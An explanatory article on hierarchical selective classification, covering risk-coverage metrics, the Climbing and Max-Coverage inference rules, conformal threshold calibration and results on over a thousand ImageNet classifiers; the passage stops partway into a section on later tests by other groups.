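# Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv on hierarchical selective classification

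## From declining to answer to giving a broader answer

Hierarchical selective classification lets an uncertain image classifier give a less specific answer. For example, a model that cannot tell which breed of dog a photograph shows can still answer "dog". The method developed from selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer when its confidence is low but cannot give a broader answer.

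Shani Goren, Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv introduced the method in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*. All three are researchers at the Technion in Israel, and Galil and El-Yaniv also work at the chipmaker Nvidia. They posted the paper in May 2024, presented it that December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and revised it in January 2025. Their 2026 work applies the idea to text that language models write.

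### How selective classification works

An ordinary classifier always outputs one of its classes, even for a photograph too blurred to recognize. A selective classifier adds a second function that can withhold the answer. In the usual notation, f is the classifier and g is the selector. For an input x, the selective classifier returns f(x) if g(x) = 1 and withholds it if g(x) = 0.

The selector needs a signal of when f is likely to be wrong. Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers, one per class, that sum to one. The largest is the usual confidence score. The selector accepts the answer only if this score is above a threshold θ. Raising θ means fewer answers and, if the score is good enough, a lower error rate among them. This works even if the score is not a true probability, as long as it ranks right answers above wrong ones, a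 point that Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) make in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*.

Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of inputs that receive an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

φ(f, g) = E[g(X)]

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / φ(f, g)

E stands for the average over all inputs X and their true labels Y, and ℓ is the loss, normally 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose a model sees 100 images, answers 80 and gets 4 of those wrong. Its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 4/80, or 5%. The second formula divides by coverage, so the error rate excludes the 20 refusals.

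Each threshold gives one risk and one coverage, and plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, drew this curve for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. When the network answered on all 10,000 test images, it was wrong about 29% of the time. When it answered only on the half where it was most confident, the error rate fell to about 6%. A perfect confidence score would have ranked every mistake below every correct answer, keeping the risk at zero until coverage reached 71%.

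The same paper summarized the curve with a single number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). With n test images there are n thresholds worth trying, assuming no ties, and AURC is the average selective risk over all of them, so lower is better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret AURC as an estimate of the expected selective risk when the required coverage is picked at random.

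### From Chow to 523 classifiers

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace the reject option to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. They adopted the name "selective classification" for it and asked how much coverage a learner must give up to reach a given risk. They studied an idealised setting in which one of the learner's candidate rules is always correct. If there are finitely many candidates, the learner can guarantee zero error by answering only where all the rules that fit its training data agree, and with enough data it will still answer nearly every input. With infinitely many candidates, this high coverage is no longer guaranteed. Even for linear classifiers, there are data distributions on which a learner must refuse every input to guarantee zero error.

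Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the idea to deep networks in 2017, and were much more practical about it. They took the network as already trained and learned only the threshold. The user names a tolerable error rate and a small probability of failure. The algorithm then searches the thresholds on a labelled sample and returns one whose true risk stays below the target, except with that small probability. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee a top-5 error of 2% with probability 99.9% while answering almost 60% of the images. (Top-5 error counts a miss only when the true class is absent from the model's five best guesses.)

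AURC followed in 2018 and let researchers compare confidence scores without first fixing a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *SelectiveNet* (2019) then replaced the ready-made classifier with one trained together with the selector. The two are separate outputs of one network, trained for a coverage that the user chooses in advance.

In 2023, Galil, Mohammed Dabbah and El-Yaniv moved from building selective classifiers to measuring them, in a study of 523 ImageNet classifiers. Goren and colleagues draw on two of its findings. Knowledge distillation, which trains one network to imitate the outputs of another, improves selective performance, and temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number, also helps. In their 2024 paper, Goren and colleagues study the hierarchical setting in a similar way, with more than twice as many models.

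These tools are still used. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, evaluates its confidence scores by AURC and sets its thresholds with the 2017 algorithm.

### The brain scan

In all of this work, the model either names a class or declines to answer. Goren and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a hypothetical classifier of brain tumours, some benign and some malignant. On one scan, the model gives three malignant subtypes a probability of 0.33 each. With any threshold above 0.33, a selective classifier declines to answer. Yet the three probabilities add up to 0.99, which strongly supports answering "malignant", the part of the diagnosis that calls for immediate action.

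The arithmetic depends on the probabilities being trustworthy, as the authors say, and on which classes the model confuses. If the model had split its probability evenly between one benign and one malignant subtype, the only class containing both would have been "tumour", which was already known. A broader answer helps when the classes that the model confuses are also neighbours in the hierarchy, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

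Jia Deng and colleagues had already used broader classes as a fallback in 2012, trading off specificity against accuracy, and Valmadre compared such methods across many thresholds in *Hierarchical Classification at Multiple Operating Points* (2022). Goren and colleagues start from selective classification and treat a broader answer as a partial refusal, so they need definitions of risk and coverage that apply to partial refusals.

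### Scoring a partial answer

The method starts with a tree of classes. Its leaves are the most specific classes, which the model learned to tell apart. An internal node is a broader class containing several leaves, and the root contains everything. For ImageNet, the tree comes from WordNet, a database of English words that records what each thing is a kind of. Biological datasets can use the taxonomy of species. Where no tree exists, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv suggest generating one with a language model.

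An answer is correct if it is the true leaf or any of that leaf's ancestors. For a photograph of a Labrador, "Labrador", "dog", "mammal" and "animal" are all correct, and "golden retriever" is wrong. Hierarchical risk is the share of predictions that are wrong in this sense. Writing A(y) for the true class y together with its ancestors, and m for the number of images,

R^H = (1/m) · (number of images whose prediction lies outside A(y))

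On its own this is useless as a target. The root is an ancestor of every class, so a model that answers "root" every time has a risk of zero and has told nobody anything. Hierarchical coverage is there to penalise that. It measures how far an answer narrows down the possibilities:

φ(v) = 1 − log(leaves under v) / log(all leaves)

The logarithms come from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in information theory. If all the leaves under a node are equally likely, the uncertainty left after the model predicts that node is the logarithm of the number of leaves. The formula compares this with the uncertainty at the root, where nothing is known, so a leaf scores 1 and the root scores 0.

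In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a node with 5 leaves under it scores about 0.77 and one with 120 leaves scores about 0.31. Narrowing 1,000 candidates down to one takes about ten halvings, and each halving adds about 0.1 to the score. So a node with 500 leaves scores about 0.1, and a node with two leaves scores about 0.9.

A model's coverage is the average of these scores over its predictions. A given figure is harder to interpret than in the older setting, because models that behave very differently can have the same coverage. A coverage of 0.8 could come from a model that predicts a leaf for 80% of images and the root for the rest, or from one that narrows every image down to about four classes.

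Plotting hierarchical risk against hierarchical coverage gives a curve like the older risk-coverage curve, and the area under this new curve is called hAURC. For one large vision transformer, a common type of image network, Goren and colleagues report a risk of 0.13 at full coverage, where the model always names a leaf. At a threshold of 0.77, the risk drops to 0.04 and the coverage to 0.8.

Assuming that all leaves are equally likely keeps the formula simple, but it ignores how common the classes are. If a node has two leaves and 99 out of 100 cases belong to the first, naming the node almost settles which leaf is correct, yet it scores the same as a node with two evenly matched leaves. The score also depends on how finely the dataset is divided into classes. In a set of 1,000 classes, "dog" scores 0.31 if 120 of them are breeds of dog and 0.77 if only five are, although the user learns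 the same thing in both cases.

More seriously, the formula ignores what the answer is for. Suppose the tumour tree has three malignant and three benign subtypes. "Malignant" then scores 1 − log 3 / log 6, or about 0.39, and naming the subtype adds the other 0.61. Identifying the tumour as malignant therefore counts for less than then naming its subtype, which is roughly the reverse of the lesson of the brain scan. This doesn't make the measure wrong, since it is meant only to measure information, but a hospital would want to weight the nodes itself.

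Hierarchical risk is similarly blunt, because calling a Labrador a golden retriever counts as much as calling it a snake. For this problem, Goren and colleagues do offer an alternative in an appendix. They find the most specific node that contains both the prediction and the truth, and set the loss to 1 minus that node's coverage divided by the prediction's coverage. If the model predicts the wrong leaf and the shared node has 5 of 1,000 leaves, the loss is about 0.23. If the shared node has 500 leaves, the loss is 0.9. Their main results use the simple version, in which every mistake has a loss of 1.

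### Whether the old definitions are a special case

Goren and colleagues present their framework as an extension of selective classification. If so, its quantities should reduce to those of selective classification when the tree has only a root and leaves. In such a tree, the model can either predict an exact class or return the root, which is uninformative.

The paper points out that its definition of coverage matches the ordinary one when the classifier can answer only with a leaf or the root. Every leaf scores 1 and the root, which amounts to declining to answer, scores 0, so the average is the share of images that are given a specific class.

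Hierarchical risk counts a refusal as a success, because a refusal is now a prediction of the root, which is always correct. In the earlier example, the model answers 80 of 100 images and gets 4 wrong, so its selective risk is 4/80, or 5%. Its hierarchical risk, as the paper defines it, is 4/100, or 4%, because the new formula does not divide by coverage. This change is almost certainly deliberate, since Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv observe that labelling every image as the root would give 100% hierarchical accuracy, which is true only if refusals count as correct.

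The difference between selective risk and hierarchical risk grows as the model answers fewer images. If it answers 10 out of 100 and gets 2 wrong, its selective risk is 20% and its hierarchical risk is 2%.

Dividing the risk by hierarchical coverage does not work in a deeper tree, because the result is no longer an error rate. If every prediction has a coverage of 0.3 and half of them are wrong, the quotient is about 1.67. Dividing by the share of predictions below the root would restore the old 5%, but it would also count an answer one step below the root as a full answer, even though such an answer is barely more informative than a refusal. Leaving the risk undivided is defensible, but the new risk then does not contain the old one as a special case.

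Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) also argue independently for the undivided kind of risk. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, they propose replacing AURC with AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. Generalized risk is the share of all cases that the model both answers and gets wrong. In a tree with only a root and leaves, this equals hierarchical risk, so hAURC equals AUGRC and differs from AURC.

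They object that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident mistakes. Suppose a model ranks 100 images by confidence and makes one mistake. If the mistake comes first in the ranking, the selective risk is 1 when the model answers one image, 1/2 when it answers two, and so on down to 1/100, and the average is about 0.052. If the mistake comes 51st, the average is about 0.007, less than a seventh as large. If the risk is not divided by the fraction of images answered, the two averages are 0.010 and 0.005.

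This can reverse the ranking of two methods. On CIFAR-10, a simpler relative of CIFAR-100, Traub and colleagues found a method that was both more accurate and better at ranking its own mistakes than a rival, yet AURC still ranked the rival higher. The cause was a handful of confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets. That is a fairly strong case for the undivided risk when the aim, as with hAURC, is to compare methods over all thresholds.

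An hAURC from the 2024 paper therefore cannot be compared with an AURC from an older one. Comparisons within the paper are safer, because Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv treat the plain refuse-or-answer method as predicting the root whenever it refuses to answer, so the same definition of risk applies to it. Traub and colleagues reserve selective risk for cases where someone has already fixed a threshold and received an answer. In the example of the 100 images, a person who receives one of the 80 answers faces a 5% chance that it is wrong, even though the hierarchical risk is 4%.

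## Choosing the level and the threshold

Risk and coverage evaluate the answers a model has already given. To produce those answers, the method needs an inference rule that picks a node for each image at a given threshold, and a way to set that threshold. Neither requires retraining the model.

### Picking a node

An ordinary classifier gives probabilities only to leaves. Goren and colleagues first apply temperature scaling, then give each internal node the sum of the probabilities of the leaves under it, so the root's probability is always 1. Scaling matters more here than in ordinary selective classification because small errors in the leaf probabilities can add up in a node with dozens of leaves under it. Scaling never changes which leaf is most likely, only the probabilities of that leaf and the nodes above it.

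The paper proposes a rule called Climbing, which starts at the most likely leaf and moves up one parent at a time until it reaches a node whose probability meets the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, a vision transformer labels a photograph of a Labrador "golden retriever" with a probability of 0.29. Any threshold above 0.29 moves the answer up to a node that contains both breeds, which makes it correct. Davis and colleagues had already used climbing from the most likely leaf in 2019, according to *Hierarchical Classification at Multiple Operating Points*.

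Max-Coverage searches the whole tree for the most specific node that meets the threshold and breaks ties by probability. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv credit this baseline to Valmadre, but Deng, Krause and colleagues had tested the same rule in 2012, under the name MAX-REW, in *Hedging Your Bets*. Jumping, which appears only in an appendix of the 2024 paper, also starts at the most likely leaf. At each step it moves to the most likely node on the next level up, even if that node is not an ancestor of the current one.

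A small tree shows how the rules differ. Group A contains the leaves a1 (probability 0.30) and a2 (0.05), and group B contains b1 (0.25), b2 (0.20) and b3 (0.20). Group A therefore has a probability of 0.35 and group B has 0.65.

| Threshold | Climbing | Max-Coverage | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | a1 | a1 | a1 |
| 0.32 | A | A | B |
| 0.40 | root | B | B |
| 0.70 | root | root | root |

If the truth is a1, raising the threshold from 0.32 to 0.40 turns Max-Coverage's correct answer into a wrong one, even though a higher threshold is supposed to make the model more cautious. A rule has monotonicity in correctness if raising the threshold never does this. Climbing has this property because it only moves to an ancestor, and every ancestor of a correct node is also correct.

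The paper defines a second property, monotonicity in coverage, which means that raising the threshold never makes an answer more specific. Climbing and Max-Coverage both have this property. Jumping has neither property, because the most likely node on a higher level may lie in another branch and contain fewer leaves.

Climbing gives safer but less informative answers. At a threshold of 0.40, it returns the root, which cannot be wrong but is uninformative, even though the model gave B a probability of 0.65. Max-Coverage returns B, which is right 65% of the time if the probabilities are accurate.

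The two rules are closer at thresholds above 0.5. Two separate branches cannot both hold more than half of the probability, so the nodes that qualify form a single path down from the root, as Valmadre points out. Max-Coverage takes the lowest node on that path. Climbing starts at the likeliest leaf and joins the path at the same node or a higher one. Climbing is therefore never more specific than Max-Coverage and never wrong where Max-Coverage is right. Raising a threshold that is already above 0.5 also cannot make Max-Coverage's correct answers wrong.

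### Fitting the threshold to a target accuracy

The user chooses a target accuracy, 1 − α, and supplies a calibration set of n labelled images. For each image, the algorithm finds θᵢ, the lowest threshold at which the answer would be correct. With Climbing, it starts at the most likely leaf and sets θᵢ to 0. Whenever the current node is wrong, it raises θᵢ to just above that node's probability and moves to the parent, stopping at the first correct node. In the small tree, θᵢ is 0 if the true label is a1, just above 0.30 if it is a2, and just above 0.35 if it is any leaf in B.

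The algorithm then sorts the n values and takes the one at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 5,000 images and a 95% target, 5,001 × 0.95 is 4,750.95, so the threshold is the 4,751st value.

This recipe comes from split conformal prediction, which uses held-back data to build sets of classes that contain the true class with a chosen probability. The recipe assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as with random draws from one source. The new image's θ is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the sorted list, so it is at or below the k-th calibration value with probability k/(n + 1). Here that is 4,751/5,001, or just over 95%.

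That probability is an average over all the calibration sets that the user might have drawn. Theorem 1 of the paper describes how far a single set can stray from it. Let C be the share of new images whose θ is at or below the chosen threshold. The theorem states that

P(|C − (1 − α)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

ε is the margin of error, and δ is the chance that C falls outside it. ε can be found by replacing each θ with the share of all images that have a lower θ. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so C behaves like the k-th smallest of n random numbers in that range, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For 5,000 images and a 95% target, this is Beta(4751, 250), which puts C within about 0.5 percentage points of the target with 90% probability. With 500 images, the margin is about 1.6 points. A user can fix any three of α, n, ε and δ and calculate the fourth.

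C is the model's accuracy only if the inference rule satisfies monotonicity in correctness. Climbing has this property, so an image that is correct at its own θ stays correct at every higher threshold. Under Max-Coverage, an image whose truth is a1 has θ = 0 and therefore counts as a success at a threshold of 0.40, even though the rule wrongly answers B there. With enough such images, the real accuracy would fall below the target.

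The proof also assumes that no two calibration images have the same θ. This is false in practice, because every image the model gets right at the leaf has θ = 0. For a model that is right on 80% of images, four fifths of the sorted θ values are zero. With a 70% target, the chosen threshold is then 0, the model always names a leaf, and its accuracy is 80%. The user gets at least the requested accuracy, but the result is not within ε of it. The two-sided statement therefore needs a target above the model's ordinary accuracy.

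The guarantee is for an average over images, so accuracy can be 95% overall but 70% on a rare class. Because answers of "root" count as correct, the error rate among the informative answers can exceed 5%. The guarantee holds only if new images resemble the calibration set, so a threshold fitted to one hospital's scans may fail on another's.

### The comparison with DARTS

The main rival is DARTS (Dual Accuracy Reward Trade-off Search), which Deng and colleagues designed to give as much correct information as possible at a required accuracy. Each node v has a reward r(v), the information gained from a correct answer there, which is proportional to its hierarchical coverage. For each image, DARTS picks the node with the largest value of

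(r(v) + λ) · p(v)

where p(v) is the node's probability. At λ = 0 this maximises the expected amount of correct information. As λ grows, the differences in reward matter less and the probability matters more, until the root wins. A binary search finds the λ at which accuracy on held-out images reaches the target. Deng and colleagues stopped the search when the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy was close enough to the target, which builds in some caution.

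In the small tree, with rewards measured in bits, DARTS returns a1 until λ reaches about 0.62, then B until about 1.37, and then the root. If the true label is a1, the output is correct, then wrong, then correct again, so DARTS also lacks monotonicity in correctness.

Goren and colleagues compared DARTS with their threshold algorithm on 1,115 ImageNet models. For each model and target accuracy, they ran both methods 1,000 times, each time with a new random calibration set of 5,000 images. The error in the table is the mean distance, in percentage points, between the target and the accuracy on test images.

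| Target accuracy | Error, DARTS | Error, threshold algorithm | Coverage, DARTS | Coverage, threshold algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14.52 | 10.79 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 4.86 | 2.19 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 99.5% | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The large errors at the 70% target are mostly harmless, because most of the models exceed 70% accuracy even when they name a leaf every time, and no threshold can make them less accurate than that. The same thing happened with six models trained on iNat21, a dataset of 10,000 species. Their accuracy stayed at about 91.2% at every target, so their error was 21.22 points at 70%, 11.22 at 80% and 1.22 at 90%.

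DARTS exceeds low targets by even more, because it sometimes prefers a broader node even at λ = 0. If two sibling leaves in a tree with 1,000 leaves each have a probability of 0.5, naming their parent earns an expected 0.9 of the maximum reward, while naming either leaf earns 0.5. DARTS's inability to reach full coverage seems a small loss, although Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv count it as a defect. In the 2012 tests on 1,000 ImageNet classes, DARTS at λ = 0 was correct on 70.5% of images, against 41.5% for always naming a leaf, and it also gave slightly more correct information.

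The reported errors of 0.02 are presumably errors in the mean accuracy over the 1,000 runs, where misses above and below the target cancel out. They show that the threshold algorithm has almost no systematic bias, but a user with one calibration set should expect a larger miss. By the theorem's Beta distribution, accuracy with a single set of 5,000 images differs from a 95% target by about 0.25 points on average.

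At a 99% target, the threshold algorithm's coverage is almost twice that of DARTS. Part of this gap probably comes from where the DARTS search stops. DARTS missed the target by 0.63 points, and its low coverage suggests that it mostly overshot, which would put its real accuracy near 99.6%. At a 99.5% target, the threshold algorithm's coverage is 0.26, not far above DARTS's 0.22 at the 99% target. So the threshold algorithm's advantage may come more from hitting the target than from choosing better nodes, although hitting the target is what the user asked for.

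DARTS also failed in some cases. With a 95% target, it returned the root for every image on one ResNet-152, a widely used image network, and missed the target on a larger model, EVA-Giant. Deng and colleagues proved that the search finds the best trade-off if the probabilities are spread continuously. Otherwise the accuracy can jump past the target as λ changes, which might explain such failures.

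### Conformal risk control

The 2024 paper includes another baseline, conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to any loss that never rises as answers become more cautious. It picks the least cautious setting at which the calibration losses, plus the worst possible loss on the new image, average no more than a chosen limit. Its accuracy error was far higher than the other two methods', and highest at a 95% target. The standard version for hierarchies limits the number of steps up the tree from the answer to a correct one. If the baseline used that loss, it was not designed to control accuracy.

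The method is overcautious because it allows for the worst case on the new image. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, showed how to remove some of this excess caution with a procedure called recertification. It calculates how much of the permitted loss remains unused for each possible label of the new image, and uses that remainder to give more specific answers while keeping the guarantee.

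They tested it on CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 groups of five. One of the rules they improved is in effect Climbing on a tree with three levels. With 50 calibration images and a limit of 15%, recertification raised the average loss from 14.21% to 14.95% and cut the average size of an answer from 10.77 classes to 8.92. With n calibration images, the allowance for the new image is one loss among n + 1, so recertification should recover much less when n is 5,000.

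### Rules for a chosen metric

Climbing and Max-Coverage are heuristics that researchers design first and score with a metric afterwards. In *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) instead start from the metric and derive the rule, so the rule depends on the metric. Given a penalty for every pair of answer and truth, the best answer is the one with the lowest expected penalty, provided the probabilities are accurate. If the penalty is the number of steps in the tree between answer and truth, the best answer is the deepest node with a probability above 0.5, which is Max-Coverage with its threshold at 0.5.

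The gains over DARTS, threshold rules and other heuristics were modest, between 1% and 5% on most metrics. They grew when Plaud and colleagues blurred the images. On a clear photograph, one leaf has nearly all the probability, so any sensible rule picks it.

The same reasoning applies to hierarchical risk and coverage. If the probabilities are accurate, the best trade-off between them comes from picking the node with the largest value of coverage plus a constant times probability. None of the rules above does exactly this. In the small tree, as the constant grows, the best answer moves from a1 straight to the root, skipping B because it rules out too little to justify a 35% chance of error. Climbing does nearly the same, but stops briefly at A. By Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv's measures, skipping B is therefore less wasteful than it looks.

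### Answers of more than one node

All of these rules return a single node, which is a problem when the classes the model confuses lie in different branches. Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, let the user choose the maximum number of nodes in an answer, r, with a conformal guarantee that the answer contains the true class. For a photograph of the wildflower *Lotus corniculatus*, the best single node was the root, which covers all 1,000 species in the dataset. With up to three nodes allowed, the answer was three similar-looking species, including the right one.

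On that dataset, with a 90% target, single-node answers contained 521 species on average, and answers of up to three nodes contained 390. A conformal method that did not use the tree produced sets of only about 26 species, but listing them took 24 separate nodes.

For single nodes, Mortier and colleagues also climb from the most likely leaf, but they use a random draw to decide whether to keep the last node or step back to the one below. This brings accuracy very close to the target, which is not always an advantage. On DBpedia, a text dataset with 219 classes, the classifier's best guess was right 93.9% of the time. At a 90% target, the algorithm of Goren and colleagues would set the threshold to 0 and return that guess. The randomised method was right 90.1% of the time, and its answers contained 26.6 classes on average.

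den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, do not fix the number of nodes. Their method picks the answer with the lowest cost, which counts the nodes in the answer and adds a smaller charge for each leaf under them. To keep the guarantee, it calibrates all the candidate answers together, so that choosing among them afterwards is safe.

On ImageNet, at a 98% target, ordinary conformal prediction listed 11 classes on average. The hierarchical answers had 3.7 nodes but covered 86 classes, and the lowest single node containing each ordinary list covered 345. There is little evidence so far on whether people find fewer, broader names easier to use. Den Hengst and colleagues preferred the hierarchical answers in 71% of the ImageNet cases they judged, but they were rating their own method and could tell which answers came from it.

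## What the tests on ImageNet models found

Goren and colleagues tested their inference rules on 1,115 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from two public libraries and six models for iNat21, a dataset of species photographs. They did not retrain any of these models for the main tests. They ran each ImageNet model on the benchmark's validation set, which has 50 labelled photographs for each of the 1,000 classes, and applied each rule to the resulting probabilities.

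With so many models, the results are unlikely to depend on the peculiarities of one architecture. But all the ImageNet models were tested on the same 50,000 photographs with the same class tree. The paper's narrow error margins therefore measure only the variation between models, and other images or another tree could change the results by more than those margins.

It is less clear which iNat21 images the models were tested on. The main text mentions validation images, but an appendix describes the dataset as iNat21-Mini with 50 images per species. Park, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition*, list iNat21-Mini as 500,000 training images and 100,000 test images for 10,000 species, so 50 per species matches the training set. If the models had been trained on the same images, their iNat21 scores would be too good.

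### The gain from a broader answer

The main test compared Climbing and Max-Coverage with a plain selective classifier, which predicts a leaf or returns the root. On ImageNet, the mean hAURC (multiplied by 1,000, as in the paper) was 42.27 for the plain classifier, 39.99 for Max-Coverage and 36.51 for Climbing. This means that, averaged over all levels of coverage, about 4.2% of the plain classifier's predictions were wrong, compared with 3.7% of Climbing's.

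On ImageNet, the mean hierarchical gain was 6.92% for Max-Coverage and 14.94% for Climbing. On iNat21, the gains were 10.45% and 23.94%. These figures are averages of each model's percentage gain, so the ImageNet figures differ from the 5.4% and 13.6% calculated from the mean hAURCs. They are higher because models that started with a low hAURC tended to have larger percentage gains.

Goren and colleagues point out that Climbing's gain is more than double that of Max-Coverage. Most of the difference comes from temperature scaling, which they applied only to Climbing in this comparison. An appendix gives the ImageNet results for all three rules with and without scaling.

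| Rule | hAURC × 1,000, unscaled | Gain, unscaled | hAURC × 1,000, scaled | Gain, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf or root | 42.27 | – | 41.16 | – |
| Max-Coverage | 39.99 | 6.92% | 37.21 | 11.09% |
| Climbing | 39.24 | 8.26% | 36.51 | 12.51% |

When both rules get the same scaling, they clearly beat the plain classifier, and Climbing is only slightly ahead of Max-Coverage. The two rules differ by 3.48 points of hAURC in the main comparison, but scaling accounts for 2.78 of those points and the rule itself for 0.70. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that Climbing does better because models learn to classify leaves, which makes the most likely leaf a good place to start. That may be right, but the difference is small. A better reason to choose Climbing is that it is monotonic in correctness, which the accuracy guarantee requires.

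Scaling lowered hAURC by about 7% for each hierarchical rule, but by 2.6% for the plain classifier. This fits Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv's point that small errors add up in the broader classes.

The gain from broader answers falls to 4.71% for Climbing and 3.31% for Max-Coverage under the paper's alternative risk, which weights mistakes by their severity. This is probably because broader answers mostly prevent confusions between neighbouring classes, which this risk already treats as minor. Climbing's lead is also doubtful here. The two hAURCs are only 2% apart, and if Max-Coverage again went without temperature scaling, treating both methods the same way could reverse their order.

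### Which kinds of training help

Like the 2023 study of 523 classifiers, the paper also asks which training methods produce good models for the task. Goren and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture, one trained with a given method and one without it, using Climbing throughout. They looked at five kinds of training:

- CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining), in which a model learns to match images to their captions. The models then had further training on ImageNet labels.
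- Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, with roughly 12,000 or 21,000 classes.
- Semi-supervised or weakly supervised learning, which adds images with no labels or unreliable ones.
- Knowledge distillation, or learning to imitate another model.
- Adversarial training, which adds images altered to mislead the model.

The table gives the median relative improvements.

| Training | Models | Rise in accuracy | Fall in hAURC |
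|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16 | 7.90% | 38.14% |
| Larger ImageNet | 61 | 1.96% | 19.47% |
| Semi-supervised | 11 | 4.12% | 18.97% |
| Distillation | 42 | 1.48% | 11.73% |
| Adversarial | 8 | 0.85% | 5.92% |

A more accurate model usually has a lower hAURC, so better accuracy alone might explain these falls. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) discusses the same accuracy bias in measures for ordinary selective classification. Goren and colleagues argue that accuracy is not the whole explanation. CLIP is first in both columns and adversarial training is last, but between them, a larger rise in accuracy does not always come with a larger fall in hAURC.

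The percentages in the two columns are not directly comparable. If a model is right on 80% of images, a relative rise of 7.9% takes its accuracy to 86.3%. Its error rate falls from 20% to 13.7%, a reduction of almost a third. A 38% fall in hAURC is much less surprising compared with that reduction than with the 7.9% rise in accuracy.

For the plain leaf-or-root rule, the effect of accuracy can be calculated. Let e be the model's error rate when it always names a leaf, and let AUROC be the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Then

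hAURC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC)

This follows from picking two images at random and setting the threshold at the second image's confidence. hAURC is then the probability that the model answers the first image and gets it wrong. If the model is wrong about both images, the first has the higher confidence half the time, which contributes e²/2. If it is wrong about only the first, the first has the higher confidence with probability 1 − AUROC.

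An accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.86 give an hAURC of 0.042, close to the average in the study. If training then raises accuracy by the median amount and leaves AUROC unchanged, the formula predicts a fall in hAURC of about 39% for CLIP and 21% for semi-supervised learning, close to the observed falls. It predicts smaller falls than observed for pretraining on a larger ImageNet (10%, against 19.47%) and for distillation (8%, against 11.73%).

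These estimates are rough because the study used Climbing and the models had different starting accuracies. With a starting accuracy of 75%, the prediction for CLIP is about 31%. The estimates still support the paper's argument for pretraining and, more weakly, for distillation. They give little reason to think CLIP does more than raise accuracy, though the paper presents CLIP as its most striking case.

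Goren and colleagues offer two explanations for CLIP's lead. Captions may teach a model concepts that images alone do not convey, or the lead may come from the amount of data, since the CLIP models learned from 400 million or about two billion captioned images. The comparison cannot separate their effects because the CLIP models differ from their counterparts in both respects. Some of the CLIP models also had extra training on the 12,000-class ImageNet, which the study elsewhere treats as a separate method.

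Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv compared the training methods by hAURC, which also improves when a model gets better at classifying leaves. Comparing hierarchical gains would have been more informative. They suggest that hierarchical gain might show which models understand the hierarchy better, because it compares each model with itself.

Goren and colleagues also compared zero-shot CLIP models with versions that had the same frozen image features and a final layer trained on ImageNet. A zero-shot CLIP model chooses the class whose written description best matches the image. The trained layer lowered hAURC by 45% on average (range 32% to 53%), so zero-shot matching makes poor use of CLIP's image features for this task. Every model with a trained layer also had a higher AUROC, so at least part of the improvement came from better ranking. Accuracy probably rose as well, but the comparison does not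 include it.

### Calibration and training for the task

Goren and colleagues also examined whether broader answers make a model's confidence more trustworthy. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Climbing's average error over all 1,115 models was lower than the plain classifier's at nearly every level of coverage.

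Some of this improvement may come from temperature scaling, which is meant to reduce calibration error. The paper includes this scaling in its definition of Climbing but does not report whether it was also applied to the plain classifier in this test.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv also tried to train models specifically for hierarchical selective classification. They could not optimise hAURC directly, so they trained models to predict the most specific class that two images share. For example, two Labradors share "Labrador", while a Labrador and a golden retriever share "retriever". At test time, they paired each image with itself. The best version lowered hAURC by 3% to 5%, less than the median reduction for any of the five training methods.

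Even this small gain is uncertain. Goren and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the ImageNet validation set, which they also use for testing in most of their experiments, and they do not say which images they used to score the result. If they scored it on the same images they used for fine-tuning, the models may have memorised some of the answers.

### Tests by other groups

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, used hierarchical selective classification as a baseline under much harder conditions than in the original tests. In their main test, 90% of the training images had only a broad label, such as "cargo ship". One class in every group, such as "bulk carrier", never had a specific label, so the correct answer for its images was the broad class.

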